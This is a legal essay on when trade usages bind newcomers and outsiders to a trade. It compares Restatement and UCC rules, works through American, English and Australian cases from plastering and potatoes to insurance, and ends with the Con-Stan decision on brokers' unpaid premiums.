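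Section 220, which covers usages of every kind, helps the newcomer more. An agreement takes its meaning from a usage if each party knew or had reason to know of the usage, and if neither had reason to know that the other meant something inconsistent with it. So a buyer who can tell that a new seller is using a word in its ordinary sense can't keep quiet and later rely on the trade meaning. Section 1-303(d) has no such condition, although a judge could reach a similar result by asking what the parties agreed.

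Section 220 requires both parties to have reason to know of the usage, while under section 222(3) membership in the trade is enough. The easiest way to reconcile them is to treat membership as reason to know. That works for most dealers but is least convincing for one who joined the trade last month.

### The plasterers of Buffalo

Under the older law, the starting point was whether a party knew of the usage. A usage had to be long established and universal, which also let a judge presume that anyone making the kind of contract it covered knew of it.

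The New York Court of Appeals considered how far that presumption goes in *Walls v. Bailey* (1872). John Walls and his fellow plasterers had agreed to plaster George Bailey's house in Buffalo at a price per square yard. They measured the whole surface of each wall, including the windows and doors. Bailey thought he owed only for the plaster on the walls. The plasterers proved that people in their trade in Buffalo had measured this way for at least twenty years.

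Judge Folger saw nothing unreasonable in the practice. Plastering around a window frame takes more time and care than plastering a plain wall, and competition would lower the price per yard to allow for the openings. Suppose a house has 1,000 square yards of wall, including 200 of openings, and a plasterer needs $320 for the job. He can charge 40 cents for each of the 800 yards he plasters or 32 cents for all 1,000. The usage is a fair way to set prices, because a customer who knows it pays the same either way. But a customer who has not heard of it may take 32 cents as the price of a yard of plaster, expect to pay $256, and then get a bill for $320.

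At the trial, Bailey's lawyer asked him whether he had known of any such custom when he made the contract, but the judge did not let him answer. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether that ruling was correct. Folger held that knowledge of a trade's usage is a question of fact for the jury, like the existence of the usage. The jury could have presumed that Bailey knew, since he had lived in Buffalo for ten years and had grown up in the engineering and building business. But direct evidence can rebut a presumption of fact, and Bailey was entitled to testify that he had never heard of the practice. The court ordered a new trial, with one judge dissenting.

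Folger distinguished this kind of usage from one that has become part of the law. Merchants once allowed a few extra "days of grace" for paying a bill of exchange, and the practice was so universal that nobody could claim ignorance of it. A plasterers' way of measuring was local enough that someone could. In 1898 the New York Appellate Division applied the same reasoning to a party who argued that "tramway" included a platform. There was no evidence that people generally used the word that way, or that the other side knew anyone did.

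Some earlier judges had written as if a trade's usages bound everyone who dealt with it. Folger explained that many of them had sat when parties usually could not testify in their own cases, so judges had to infer what a party knew from other evidence. He added that in some of the cases both parties belonged to the same trade and "might not profess ignorance" of its technicalities. *Walls* therefore protects a plasterer's customer, but Folger did not extend it to a new plasterer. Friendly went further than Folger by giving the poultry seller, a newcomer to the trade, the benefit of *Walls*.

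### A first-time publisher

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took the stricter view of newcomers in *Berwick & Smith Co. v. Salem Press, Inc.* (1954), before the UCC was in force there. A printer had offered to bind the two-volume *Masterplots*, quoting "5,000 copies @ .561 10,000 copies @ .538." Salem Press ordered 5,000 copies of the set and understood the price to cover both volumes, but the printer charged that price for each volume.

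Binding would cost $2,805 on the publisher's reading (5,000 sets at 56.1 cents) and $5,380 on the printer's (10,000 volumes at 53.8 cents). The printer's manager testified that estimates for binding are always per volume. But two days before the quotation, the printer had sent an estimate for paper and printing that it later conceded was counted in sets. A first-time customer comparing the two documents had good reason to think that "copies" meant sets in both.

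*Masterplots* was Salem Press's first publication. Salem's general manager, Frank Magill, knew something about printing but had never had a book printed. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that his ignorance of the usage, if he was ignorant of it, was not decisive. Once a party proves a usage, courts presume that both sides contracted with it in mind, especially if they are in the same trade. The printer did not have to prove that Magill knew of the usage.

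The phrase "the same trade" is the weak point in this. Publishers buy binding from printers, and on its first book Salem Press was in much the same position as Bailey with his plaster. Bailey had more relevant experience than Magill, yet he was allowed to tell a jury that he did not know of the usage. The difference comes mostly from the court's willingness to treat book production as a single trade that includes the publisher.

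Common-law judges still use this distinction. According to Virginia CLE's *Custom and Trade Usage* (2019), a guide for lawyers in Virginia, courts there presume that two parties in the same field know its lawful and reasonable usages. If the parties are in different fields, the one relying on a usage must show that the other side knew of it, or that it was so uniform and well known where they lived that a judge can initially presume they knew.

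The UCC goes further for sales of goods. Its current official comment, reprinted by LegalFix, still does not require a usage to be universal, so a party can prove a usage even if some in the trade reject it, and then hold a newcomer to it without showing that the newcomer knew of it.

### One hundred thousand sacks

The newcomer in *Heggblade-Marguleas-Tenneco, Inc. v. Sunshine Biscuit, Inc.* (1976) was Heggblade-Marguleas-Tenneco (HMT), part of a large company and the product of two mergers. One of the businesses behind it had grown potatoes for processing but had never marketed them, while the other had marketed farm produce on a large scale but never processing potatoes. In 1970 HMT planned to plant between 1,000 and 2,000 acres and sell the crop to processors.

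John Thomas, HMT's executive vice-president, negotiated with Lon Doty, the president of Bell Brand, which made potato chips and French fries. On August 10 Doty wrote that he would like to start with 100,000 sacks for delivery the following spring and summer. Thomas agreed on August 31 and mentioned that HMT had bought fine seed from Utah. The price was $2.35 per 100-pound sack. Doty knew that HMT had never sold processing potatoes, but he did not tell Thomas that the quantity was only an estimate.

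In the processing trade, growers and buyers sign their contracts eight or nine months before the harvest, when growers can't be sure of their crop and buyers can't be sure of demand. Three witnesses testified that the trade therefore treats the quantity in the contract as a reasonable estimate. Two of them worked for Bell Brand. The third, Heinie Hoffman, was the expert HMT had hired to sell its potatoes, so his evidence was much harder for HMT to dismiss.

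When demand for its products fell in 1971, Bell Brand divided the cut among its growers and took about 60,105 sacks from HMT. The remaining 39,895 would have brought in about $94,000 at $2.35 each, and HMT claimed $87,000 in damages. A jury found for Bell Brand. Justice Franson, writing for the California Court of Appeal, upheld the verdict.

HMT argued that its officers had not known the usage, and Franson replied that Hoffman had. Hoffman had over twenty years' experience in the trade. He started work at HMT on October 1 and signed the formal contracts for it on October 17. The law imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal, so it treats the company as knowing what its agent knows about the business he handles for it. Without this rule, a company could profit from an expert's knowledge and still deny having it when that suited the company.

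The date of the contracts was more open to dispute than this suggests. Thomas had insisted to Bell Brand's potato buyer, Jean Smith, that the August letters were already a contract. If Thomas was right, HMT had made its contract a month before Hoffman arrived. But HMT's own complaint gave October 15 as the date of the contracts, and Franson relied on that. If HMT had based its complaint on the letters, it would have had a good answer to the point about Hoffman, although Bell Brand could still have argued that HMT was a member of the trade.

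A firm new to the trade that sensibly hires a veteran can no longer plead ignorance once he starts work, because his knowledge is imputed to the firm even if nobody asks him anything. That is awkward for newcomers, but the rule is still fair in HMT's case, since Hoffman had the contracts in front of him to sign and Thomas could easily have asked what 100,000 sacks meant.

### The warnings about quantity

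Smith saw Doty's letter, immediately thought 100,000 sacks was too many, and raised the matter with Thomas at least twice before the signing.

On October 17 Smith protested again, and Thomas replied that the letters were a contract whatever happened to the formal document. Smith remarked that there were going to be problems, then signed for the full amount.

Franson thought this evidence could support either side. The jury could infer that Smith had given in and accepted a fixed quantity, or that Thomas now knew Bell Brand might not be able to use so many potatoes and both men still treated the figure as an estimate. Franson noticed that nobody had written "fixed" or "firm" into the contracts, and he left the choice to the jury.

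The warnings seem weaker than he made them out to be. Smith said the number was too high, not that it was an estimate. A buyer who thinks a figure is only an estimate has less reason to fight to reduce it, so Thomas could reasonably have taken the protests as a sign that the number mattered. The missing word "firm" doesn't prove much about a newcomer either, because a seller who has never heard of the usage doesn't know there is anything to exclude.

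Section 220 of the Restatement would have given HMT a better argument here. When Thomas refused to change his position and relied on his letters, Bell Brand arguably had reason to know that he meant 100,000 sacks and not a forecast. A jury might still have rejected that argument, since Thomas admitted that he had not expected the quantity to be exact. But he had expected it to be fairly close, and Bell Brand took about 60 per cent.

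### Time in the industry

HMT also complained that the trial judge had refused to give the jury HMT's proposed instruction, under which a usage would bind a party only if that party had actual or constructive knowledge of it. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a person whether or not he has it. HMT wanted the jury to find constructive knowledge only if the usage was general and universal and the party had "been engaged in such industry for such period of time" that the law could conclusively presume it knew of the usage.

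Franson accepted the requirement of actual or constructive knowledge but rejected the requirement of time in the trade. He held that people who carry on a trade are presumed to know its prominent customs if those customs are general and universal enough, no matter how long they have been in business. He cited California decisions from 1924 and 1949.

Franson's test keeps the old language of universal custom and presumed knowledge, so it differs slightly from the UCC's rule, even though California had adopted the UCC and Franson quoted it. Under the UCC's membership ground, Bell Brand would have needed to show only that the trade regularly observed the practice and that HMT was engaged in that trade. Franson may not have needed to go that far, because Hoffman's knowledge was enough to decide the case.

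He was probably right about time. A fixed period would be arbitrary, and HMT's crop came in once a year, so a seller could make several large contracts before anyone agreed that it had been in the business long enough. The other party would also have to find out when each supplier had started. But time can still be good evidence, because a firm that has been through ten harvests has had more chances to hear of the usage than one that has been through none. A jury can consider that without making a minimum time in the trade a condition.

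### Painting the whole project

Flower City Painting Contractors was a new, Black-owned firm in Rochester, New York. In April 1973 it agreed to paint at FIGHT Village, a federally funded apartment project, for $98,499.84. The builder, Gumina Construction, had budgeted $101,000 for painting and decorating the entire project.

The price schedule listed 246 apartments by size, from $335 for one bedroom to $477.58 for four, and the total was the sum of those prices. Flower City concluded that it had to paint only the insides of the apartments. But the schedule also referred to "painting of the above mentioned project", and the specifications included exterior work. Gumina relied on a usage under which painting subcontracts in Rochester cover the entire project.

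Nearly a year later, before any painting had begun, Flower City asked for another $14,545.17 to paint exterior doors, trim, hallways, laundry rooms and other common areas. That would have brought the bill to about $113,045, roughly $12,000 over Gumina's budget. Gumina canceled the contract, and Flower City sued.

Gurfein accepted that an ordinary painting contractor in Rochester would know of the usage or have reason to know of it. But Flower City's president testified that the firm did not know, and the trial judge had not found otherwise, so the remaining question was whether it had reason to know. Federal rules required Gumina to try to recruit minority subcontractors, and Gurfein reasoned that under those rules such firms could be presumed competent but not experienced. This was Flower City's first substantial subcontract on a construction job. He thought it "unrealistic" to hold such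 a firm strictly to that standard, so the usage did not bind it, though he also found that there was no contract at all.

The prices are the best evidence against him. Gurfein mentioned in a footnote that Flower City expected a profit of about $60,000 on a $98,000 contract, which suggested that it had misjudged the work. A margin of about 60 per cent might have prompted even a beginner to ask whether the job was bigger than it looked. Even if the additional work had cost the full $14,545 that Flower City wanted for it, the firm would still have expected to make about $45,000.

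Judge Oakes dissented because he thought the contract plainly covered only the apartments. He also gave a reason to discount the prices. Gumina, the builder, had suggested the price, the form of the proposal and the scope of the work, and Flower City had followed its suggestions. Oakes saw Flower City as an inexperienced firm that had asked the builder what to bid for and believed the answer. He doubted that a subcontractor should have to know the builder's painting budget just because the main contract was on file.

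### Whether the two decisions agree

A lawyer could reconcile *Heggblade* and *Flower City* on the ground that potatoes are goods and painting is a service. The UCC's sales rules applied to HMT but not to Flower City, and Gurfein took his test from the first Restatement, under which a usage binds only a party who knows or has reason to know of it. That explanation is less useful now because section 222(3) of the second Restatement makes membership in a trade enough to bind a party to its usages in service contracts too. A painting contractor is engaged in the painting trade from its first job.

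Another difference is that Franson was reviewing a jury's verdict, while Gurfein had no finding on reason to know and decided the question himself. Franson held only that the evidence did not establish HMT's ignorance as a matter of law. A different jury could have found for HMT on much of the same evidence, and he might well have upheld that verdict too. *Heggblade* is therefore weaker authority against newcomers than its result suggests.

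The largest factual difference between the cases is Hoffman. As far as Gurfein's opinion shows, nobody comparable worked for Flower City, so there was no expert knowledge to impute to it. HMT also had years of experience in growing and marketing crops, enough to work out that a quantity agreed in October might not suit the market in June. Flower City could not have worked out from general business sense how Rochester builders divide up painting work. Smith protested before the formal contracts, whereas Gumina's written reminder about the exteriors came eleven months after Flower City had signed.

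How each firm got its contract matters less than it first appears. Gurfein emphasized that Gumina had brought in a beginner to meet a federal requirement. This makes it harder for Gumina to say that it expected a seasoned subcontractor. But Doty also knew that he was dealing with a beginner, though no regulation required him to use one. If the other side's knowledge of a firm's inexperience is a reason to excuse the firm, it should have helped HMT somewhat too.

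The remaining disagreement is that Franson would not make time in the industry a condition of constructive knowledge, while Gurfein relaxed the standard for a firm that had spent almost no time there. Gurfein could have reached the same result more simply by finding that Flower City had no reason to know, given what Gumina had told it. Relaxing the standard invites every new business to ask for the same treatment. An article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* (2023) still contrasts *Berwick* with a decision that found it "unrealistic" to hold a party to an unfamiliar usage, so the older cases still define the disagreement.

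A written trade code would have helped these newcomers more than a change in the presumption. Ratterman, general counsel of the American Institute of Steel Construction, wants other parts of the building industry to compile their usages as the steel industry has. His position gives him an interest in the idea, but a new painter can read a code in an afternoon, while the habits of Rochester builders aren't written down anywhere. Codes do not prevent every dispute. Ratterman describes a Kentucky case about unpaid steelwork in which four linked contracts all incorporated such a code, but neither the trial court nor the first appeal court used it to interpret them.

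## Customers and suppliers who deal with a trade from outside

A written code helps only people who have a reason to look for it. Fabric World, which ran a chain of fabric stores from Huntsville, Alabama, learned only at a trial that one of its suppliers belonged to an association whose published standards defined two words in Fabric World's order. Under section 1-303(d) of the UCC, a trade usage can bind a party outside the trade if that party should be aware of it. How much of another trade's vocabulary a business has to know therefore depends on how broadly "should be aware" applies.

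### "First quality"

The supplier was Foxco, a New York manufacturer of knitted fabrics. In October 1974 Fabric World's president, Glenn Jameson, ordered 12,000 yards of its "first quality" fabric for $36,705. Prices then fell sharply, and in November Fabric World canceled. Foxco replied that it had nearly finished the order and threatened to sue. Fabric World agreed to take the fabric but warned it would return the whole shipment if it found a single flaw. Foxco believed nobody could make 12,000 yards without a flaw, so it did not ship.

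Fabric World's side testified that "first quality" meant fabric with no flaws. Foxco introduced as evidence the standards of the Knitted Textile Association, which allowed certain types and amounts of flaws. Fabric World objected that it was not a member and had not known the association existed. The jury awarded Foxco $26,000, which also covered goods from an earlier order.

In the Fifth Circuit's *Foxco Industries, Ltd. v. Fabric World, Inc.* (1979), Judge Tjoflat held that the jury could see the standards. He accepted that there was no direct evidence that anyone had notified Fabric World of them, and that its objection might have had merit under the traditional rules. But under Alabama's version of the UCC, its ignorance was "of no moment", because the law presumes that parties to such a contract mean to include the usages of the trade. He quoted the UCC's two grounds for applying a usage,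 membership in the trade and awareness of the usage, but did not say which one applied.

Tjoflat should have chosen between the two grounds, because Fabric World's ignorance was irrelevant only if it and Foxco were in the same trade. Otherwise Foxco also had to show that Fabric World should have been aware of the standards. The only fact Tjoflat gave about the association's reach was that it had over 1,500 members. That is decent evidence that the knitting industry accepted the standards, but it doesn't show that retailers had heard of them, and he did not say whether any retailers were members.

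There is a reasonable case that a knitter and a fabric retailer share a trade. Both deal in fabric by the yard and follow the same two seasons a year. Both also use the term "first quality", since it describes the goods the knitter sells to the retailer, unlike the knitter's terms for setting up machines. But they do different work, and a shopkeeper may learn what "quality" means mostly from customers who sew. The shared-trade view seems better for a chain that buys fabric every season to resell. It would be much less convincing for a theater that once bought 50 yards for curtains.

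Tjoflat could have reached the same result by finding that Fabric World should have been aware of the usage. Foxco's sales manager had obtained three orders from Fabric World, so the chain had some experience of buying from knitters. If flawless fabric in that quantity is impossible to make, a regular buyer ought to have wondered what "first quality" meant. Fabric World also had a financial reason to insist on perfection. By December the fabric had lost about a fifth of its value, so getting out of the contract would have saved the chain roughly $7,300.

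The decision also leaves open whether knitters actually shipped fabric by the association's standards, a question a careful retailer might have raised. A published standard is evidence of what an association recommends, while the UCC defines a usage as a practice that people regularly observe. Tjoflat wrote that the standards "could certainly qualify" as usages, which was enough to put them before a jury.

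### The asphalt seller and the pavers

Two years later, the Ninth Circuit worked out the test that Tjoflat had skipped in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), the price-protection case from Hawaii. Shell had raised its asphalt price from $44 to $76 a ton in January 1974. It refused to hold the old price on 7,200 tons that Nanakuli needed for work it had already committed to. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Ninth Circuit restored it.

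Shell argued that its trade was the sale of asphalt, which only it and Chevron sold in Hawaii. Much of Nanakuli's evidence came from sellers of aggregate, the crushed rock that pavers mix with asphalt. One of them had protected pavers from price rises since at least 1962, and another since at least 1960. Shell said that the practices of aggregate sellers proved nothing about asphalt. The trial judge defined the trade as asphalt paving in Hawaii, which let the jury hear about both materials, and the appeal judges agreed.

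The judges started from the UCC's definition, which covers usages observed in "a place, vocation or trade". They took the "or" to mean that a usage common to the place where a company does business can bind it, even if its own trade has no such practice. But they limited this to practices so common locally that the company should be aware of them, which means "place" adds little unless the outsider had a fair chance to notice the practice. Without that limit, a company that opened a depot on Oahu would be bound by every usage common among the island's businesses.

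A party must always follow the general practices of its own trade, because the other side may assume that it will unless it indicates otherwise. When it deals outside its trade, it must follow only the practices it actually knows of and those so general that its ignorance of them is inexcusable.

The judges found no earlier UCC case on the point. They relied partly on a textbook by White and Summers, who thought that people who regularly deal with a trade should be aware of its usages, as should members of a second trade that commonly deals with the first. They gave the example of farmers, who should know something of seed selling. By that standard, Fabric World, which bought from knitters to stock its stores, would have had trouble excusing its ignorance.

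Shell was unusually close to the pavers. Its representative in Hawaii, Bohner, visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly, according to Nanakuli's vice-president, and sometimes helped prepare its bids. He belonged to an asphalt paving institute and subscribed to a journal that listed local paving projects. Nanakuli painted its trucks "Shell white". It was practically Shell's only asphalt customer on the island, and Shell had invested half a million dollars there, relying on Nanakuli's business.

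Anyone who followed the bidding that closely could see why suppliers held their prices. Government agencies awarded the largest paving contracts and refused to let the contract price rise with the cost of materials. A paver that had bid assuming asphalt at $44 a ton had to absorb any increase. An increase of $32 a ton on 7,200 tons came to about $230,000.

The judges called the circumstances "unusual, not to say unique", and their decision doesn't support a general duty to study one's customers. The trial judge had excluded evidence about cement suppliers, so he held Shell only to the practice of those who sold the two main ingredients of paving, and only two major pavers were involved. Shell had also held its own price for Nanakuli after both earlier increases under the same contract, in 1970 and 1971. The judges concluded that Shell knew of the practice, so they hardly needed their remarks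 about inexcusable ignorance, though the remarks are sensible.

The mainland managers who turned Nanakuli down in 1974 really were ignorant of the usage. They had taken over asphalt sales after a reorganization, had not seen the contracts, and searched the files for proof of past price protection instead of asking Bohner. Their ignorance did not help Shell, because other people had negotiated the contract in 1969, and a company can't get out of a term of a long contract just because the staff who understood it have retired.

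### A coppered ship

Neither Shell nor Fabric World could show a well-established rival usage of its own. Shell gave no example of a supplier that had refused price protection to a Hawaiian paver before 1974. A case is harder to decide when the same word has a different settled meaning in the place each side comes from.

In December 1827, Thomas Hazard of New York asked his Boston agents, Josiah Bradlee & Co., to insure his whaling ship, the *Dawn*, for a voyage to the Pacific. His letter described her as "newly coppered to light water mark", with leather above that. Copper sheathing kept out the worms that bore into wooden hulls. A Boston company saw the letter and wrote a policy for $15,000. The *Dawn* struck a rock at the Cape Verde Islands, lost part of her false keel, and carried on to the Pacific. When she reached Hawaii in December 1829, worms had eaten through her keel.

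The insurers refused to pay, partly because they thought Hazard had misdescribed the ship. They produced evidence that in Boston a "coppered ship" bound for Pacific whaling had copper on the bottom of her keel as well as the sides. The bottom of the *Dawn*'s keel had only leather. New York witnesses testified that she had enough copper to count as a coppered ship.

Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story presided over the trial in the federal Circuit Court in Massachusetts, as *Hazard v. New England Marine Ins. Co.* (1832). He told the jury to read the words as people in Boston would, unless the insurers knew that New Yorkers, or this owner, used them differently. He added that neither side was bound if both had innocently meant different things. This is essentially the modern doctrine of mutual misunderstanding. The jury found for the insurers.

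The US Supreme Court overturned the ruling on appeal in *Samuel Hazard's Administrator v. The New England Marine Insurance Company* (1834). Justice McLean reasoned that a New Yorker describing a ship in New York harbor would naturally use New York's terms, and that nobody could presume he knew Boston's. The insurers, however, could see where the letter came from and would naturally ask what the words meant there.

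McLean built on an existing rule that an insurer had to accept a ship from another port as seaworthy if its equipment met the custom of that port. He argued that if insurers must know how other ports equip their ships, they can equally be expected to know how other ports describe them. He wrote that people in the insurance business "are seldom ignorant of the risks they incur", and that it is in their interest to learn the usages of different ports.

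That fairly describes the insurance business, but it is not evidence of what these insurers knew. Story had assumed, for the sake of argument, that they had not "the slightest reason to conjecture" a second meaning. He also pointed out that Hazard's agents, Bradlee & Co., worked in Boston, must have known the Boston meaning as well as the insurers did, and stayed silent. McLean never answered this point. If the law imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal, as it did with the potato expert in *Heggblade*, Hazard had some responsibility for how the Boston insurers would read his letter.

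With that point included, Story's instruction on mutual mistake looks better than it did on appeal. Gurfein observed in a footnote to the FIGHT Village painting case that the lawyers in the Supreme Court saw a choice between the owner's meaning and the insurers'. They gave little attention to the possibility that there was no contract.

Winning the argument over "coppered" may not have helped Hazard's estate much. McLean agreed with Story that the policy covered only extraordinary dangers. If worms ordinarily attacked ships in the Pacific, the policy did not cover the loss, whatever "coppered" meant. The Court sent the case back for a new trial on that basis.

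### Whose language to learn

The judges expected Shell and the Boston insurers, who were suppliers, to know their customers' usages. Tjoflat held Fabric World, a customer, to its supplier's usages. These decisions don't support a general rule that customers must learn their suppliers' usages, or the reverse.

A better explanation is that the duty falls on whoever meets the usage regularly and can learn it with little effort. Shell had only one important customer to understand. An insurer that finds out what "coppered" means in New York can use the answer for every ship from that port. Fabric World could have learned what "first quality" meant to a large part of the industry by reading one set of standards, while Foxco would have had to ask each store what it expected.

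Hazard fits this less neatly. He had insured the same ship through Bradlee & Co. in 1824, so he had dealt with Boston before, and he could easily have asked in his letter. But he had no reason to think he needed to, while the insurers at least had the warning of "New York" at the top of the page. McLean seems to have given more weight to that warning, and to the insurers' profession, than to which side could have asked more easily.

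It also matters whether a party is describing its own property. Hazard could see his ship and the insurers could not, so they depended on his description and had to work out what he meant. Foxco was likewise describing its own fabric. This can't be a complete rule, because any seller could then describe its goods in jargon and leave the buyer to decode it. It is more reasonable when the buyer is in business and can tell whose jargon it is.

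### A brick house and a mountain boundary

In *Walls v. Bailey* the householder could tell the jury that he had never heard of the plasterers' method. Two North Carolina cases reached opposite results on similar pleas.

In *John W. Long v. B. and J. A. Davidson* (1888), a mason built a brick house for $2.40 per thousand bricks, "wall count, solid measure". Masons used the phrase to mean counting 18 bricks for every cubic foot of wall, without subtracting doors and windows. By that method the house had 224,835 bricks, which came to about $540. The owners had bought and used only 155,219, which came to $372.52 at the same rate. The counts differed partly because of the doors and windows and partly because the bricks were larger than usual, so fewer than 18 filled a cubic foot.

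Berry Davidson, one of the owners, testified that he had not known of any such method and that nobody had mentioned the phrase. The jury believed the mason about the phrase, and Judge Davis upheld the verdict. The phrase had one established meaning among masons and, as far as the evidence went, no other. Davis called it Davidson's "misfortune" to have agreed to it without finding out what it meant.

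Davidson was a builder and contractor who had worked in brick himself, so this was less hard on him than it would be on an ordinary householder. By his own account, he had asked before the work began whether the mason would charge for doors and windows as if they were brick, and therefore knew that the charge could be a problem.

Unlike "first quality", "wall count, solid measure" also has no everyday meaning that a customer could mistake for the trade's, so a customer who doesn't know the term will at least realize that he doesn't know it. Davis did not rely on this distinction, but it makes his decision easier to defend.

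In *Gilmer v. Young*, a case about land in the mountains, the plaintiff wanted to prove that people in western North Carolina customarily measured boundaries along the surface of the ground. A line that runs 1,000 feet up a 30-degree hillside covers only about 866 feet on a map. Both sides accepted that the buyer, who lived in New York, had no notice of any such custom when he bought the land.

The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeal court agreed. A custom must be general to count as notice to everybody, and a local one does not enter a contract unless the party actually knows of it. Under that test, it does not matter whether the New Yorker should have asked how local people measured. The Ninth Circuit's approach in *Nanakuli* would be less favorable to him, since a buyer in a district may be expected to know of a practice that everyone there follows. Under the modern Restatement,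 too, reason to know of the custom could be enough to bind him.

### People who buy insurance

Insurance policies are full of trade terms, but most people who buy them don't work in insurance, and the insurer supplies the form. American judges have therefore largely relieved ordinary customers of any duty to learn what insurers mean by those terms.

A leading authority is the Second Circuit's *Gaunt v. John Hancock Mut. Life Ins. Co.* (1947). A young man named Gaunt applied for life insurance on August 3, paid the full first premium and passed the company's medical examination. He then left Connecticut to look for work in the West. On August 25 someone found his body beside a railroad track in South Dakota, with a bullet wound in the head. The company's head office had not yet given final approval, though the trial judge found that it would have if Gaunt had lived.

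Under the printed application, the insurance would be in force from the date Gaunt completed an earlier step, if the head office approved the application "prior to my death". The company argued that without approval before death there was no insurance. Gaunt's mother replied, in effect, that a promise of cover from the earlier date must mean something. The company suggested six advantages that the earlier date would still give a customer who lived until approval. For example, the policy would mature sooner, and a birthday between that date and approval would not raise the premium.

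Judge Learned Hand accepted that an underwriter might understand the clause this way, but the company had written it for people "utterly unacquainted with the niceties of life insurance". He thought not one in a hundred of them would expect to wait for cover after paying their premium and passing their examination. Insurers who give "words of common speech an esoteric significance intelligible only to their craft" must bear the resulting confusion. The court ordered the company to pay $15,000.

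Hand applied contra proferentem, the rule that judges read unclear words against the party that wrote them. He noted that courts apply it more strictly to insurance than to other contracts because the two sides differ so much in their knowledge of the subject. He thought a customer who reads the form may take common words in their ordinary meaning, but he did not excuse people who fail to read what they sign.

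The result also fits section 220 of the Restatement, which came later, because an insurer that prints a form for the public has reason to know how the public will read it.

Judge Clark agreed that the mother should win but disliked Hand's reason. He thought the condition was clear enough to uphold with little difficulty between parties "with equal knowledge of the business and on equal terms". He preferred to say openly that the company's way of dealing with applicants was unfair. He warned that if judges kept finding ambiguity, insurers would keep refining their technical wording and customers would keep having to sue. The title of Abraham's article on the case, *Interpretation or Regulation?* (2002), summarizes the choice between Hand's approach and Clark's.

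Clark's approach is more candid, since Hand conceded that a literal reading left Gaunt without cover. But Hand's approach gives an insurer a way to comply. A company that wants to delay cover until approval can say so in words its customers will understand, and Hand thought this would have been easy.

A specialist meaning can still help a policyholder. In the D.C. Circuit's *Clapper v. Aetna Life Ins. Co.* (1946), an insurer argued that its policy did not cover a death connected with an airplane flight. The court noted that the insurer had deliberately chosen a phrase with a well-recognized technical meaning, and inferred that the exclusion required more than traveling as a passenger. Read with *Gaunt*, this means a customer may hold an insurer to a technical sense that the insurer could not enforce against the customer. That seems fair, since the insurer knows both senses and chooses the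 words.

### When the policyholder is a business

Clark's remark about equal knowledge suggests when a commercial policyholder should have to accept the industry's meaning. An insurance company that buys cover from another insurer is an insider and can't object to that meaning. A factory that insures its building is a business outside the insurance industry, so the insurer would have to show that the factory knew or had reason to know of the meaning.

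Commercial experience alone is poor evidence that an outsider knew a trade's usage. Hazard's letter to Boston suggests that he had bought a good deal of insurance. He specified how the policy should treat the ship and the outfit separately, asked for permission to stop for supplies, and haggled over half a percentage point of premium. McLean still did not presume that Hazard knew what Boston insurers meant by a coppered ship.

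Many businesses, like consumers, buy insurance on printed forms. The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) was a test case on whether various wordings in business interruption policies covered losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought it by agreement with eight insurers. A test case like this is useful only because many policyholders have the same or similar wordings. The owner of a small café with one of these policies probably had no more say in its language than Gaunt had in his, and no more reason to know how underwriters would read it.

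When a large company employs a specialist to negotiate its insurance, however, the specialist's knowledge may count as the company's own. If the company helped to write the policy, it also has little basis for asking a judge to read unclear words against the insurer alone. So who chose the words and what that person knew should matter more than the policyholder's size.

| Case | Relationship | Usage | Outcome | Deciding fact |
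|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foxco* | Fabric maker and retail chain | "First quality" allows some flaws | Maker won | The court presumed that the parties meant to include trade usages |
| *Nanakuli* | Asphalt seller and paver | Suppliers hold the old price for committed work | Paver won | The seller worked closely with a very small market |
| *Hazard* | Boston insurer and New York shipowner | "Coppered" as New Yorkers used it | Owner won on the wording | Insurers make it their business to know other ports |
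| *Long* | Mason and house owners | "Wall count, solid measure" | Mason won | The phrase had only one established meaning |
| *Gilmer* | Land in North Carolina and a buyer from New York | Measuring along the slope | Buyer won | The custom was local and he did not know of it |
| *Gaunt* | Life insurer and applicant | An underwriter's reading of "in force" | Applicant's mother won | The insurer wrote the form for laypeople |

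## Countries and treaties that ask whether the usage was well known

American judges ask what the outsider knew or should have known, while Australian and English judges mostly ask whether the usage was notorious, or well known. A notorious usage binds even a party who had never heard of it. This test is simpler to state, but courts must still decide whose knowledge counts, because a practice can be well known among bankers but unknown to nearly all their customers.

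### Paying for insurance twice

The leading Australian case is the High Court's *Con-Stan Industries of Australia Pty. Ltd. v. Norwich Winterthur Insurance (Australia) Ltd* (1986). In late 1977 Con-Stan bought three policies through a broker, Bedford, and paid Bedford the full premiums. Bedford never passed the money to the insurer, Norwich, and a court ordered Bedford to be wound up the following year. Norwich then sued Con-Stan for the premiums. Con-Stan's main defence was that, by a custom of the insurance industry, an insurer seeks payment only from the broker.

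So the outsider was relying on the trade's usage, and Norwich, the insider, argued that the usage could not be part of the contract because its customer had not known about it. If the judges had accepted this argument, a rule meant to protect ignorant outsiders would have denied this outsider a usage that favoured it.

The judges set out four propositions. First, whether a custom exists is a question of fact, so the habits of London marine insurers in the previous century were of little help. Second, the custom must be so well known and accepted that one can reasonably presume everyone making a contract in that situation included it, though acceptance need not be universal. Third, a custom can't contradict the contract's express terms. Fourth, a custom may bind a person who did not know of it.

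The last proposition simplifies an older rule. Judges used to say that ignorance was a defence, but made an exception for any usage so notorious that people dealing in that field could easily find out about it. Since notoriety was both necessary and sufficient for the exception, the High Court saw no need to ask what a party actually knew. This can also help a party who knows of an obscure practice, because their knowledge does not make it a binding custom, although the other side may still be able to prove agreement to it in some other way. Under section 1-303(d) of the UCC, that party's knowledge would be enough for the usage to count.

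Con-Stan still lost, because it had not proved the custom. Premiums normally reached insurers through brokers, but that is consistent with a rule that the customer remains liable if the broker fails to pay. Con-Stan needed to show that insurers did not pursue customers in that situation. The trial judge thought such claims were tiny compared with the $7 million or more in premiums that 27 brokers owed when they failed in the 1970s. The High Court thought it better to compare the number of claims with the number of policies on which brokers had defaulted. One witness testified that such claims had been almost unheard of before 1973 but had since become fairly common, and another knew of about a dozen at his own company. A judge in the court below had dismissed the claims as isolated exceptions, but the High Court thought there were too many for that.

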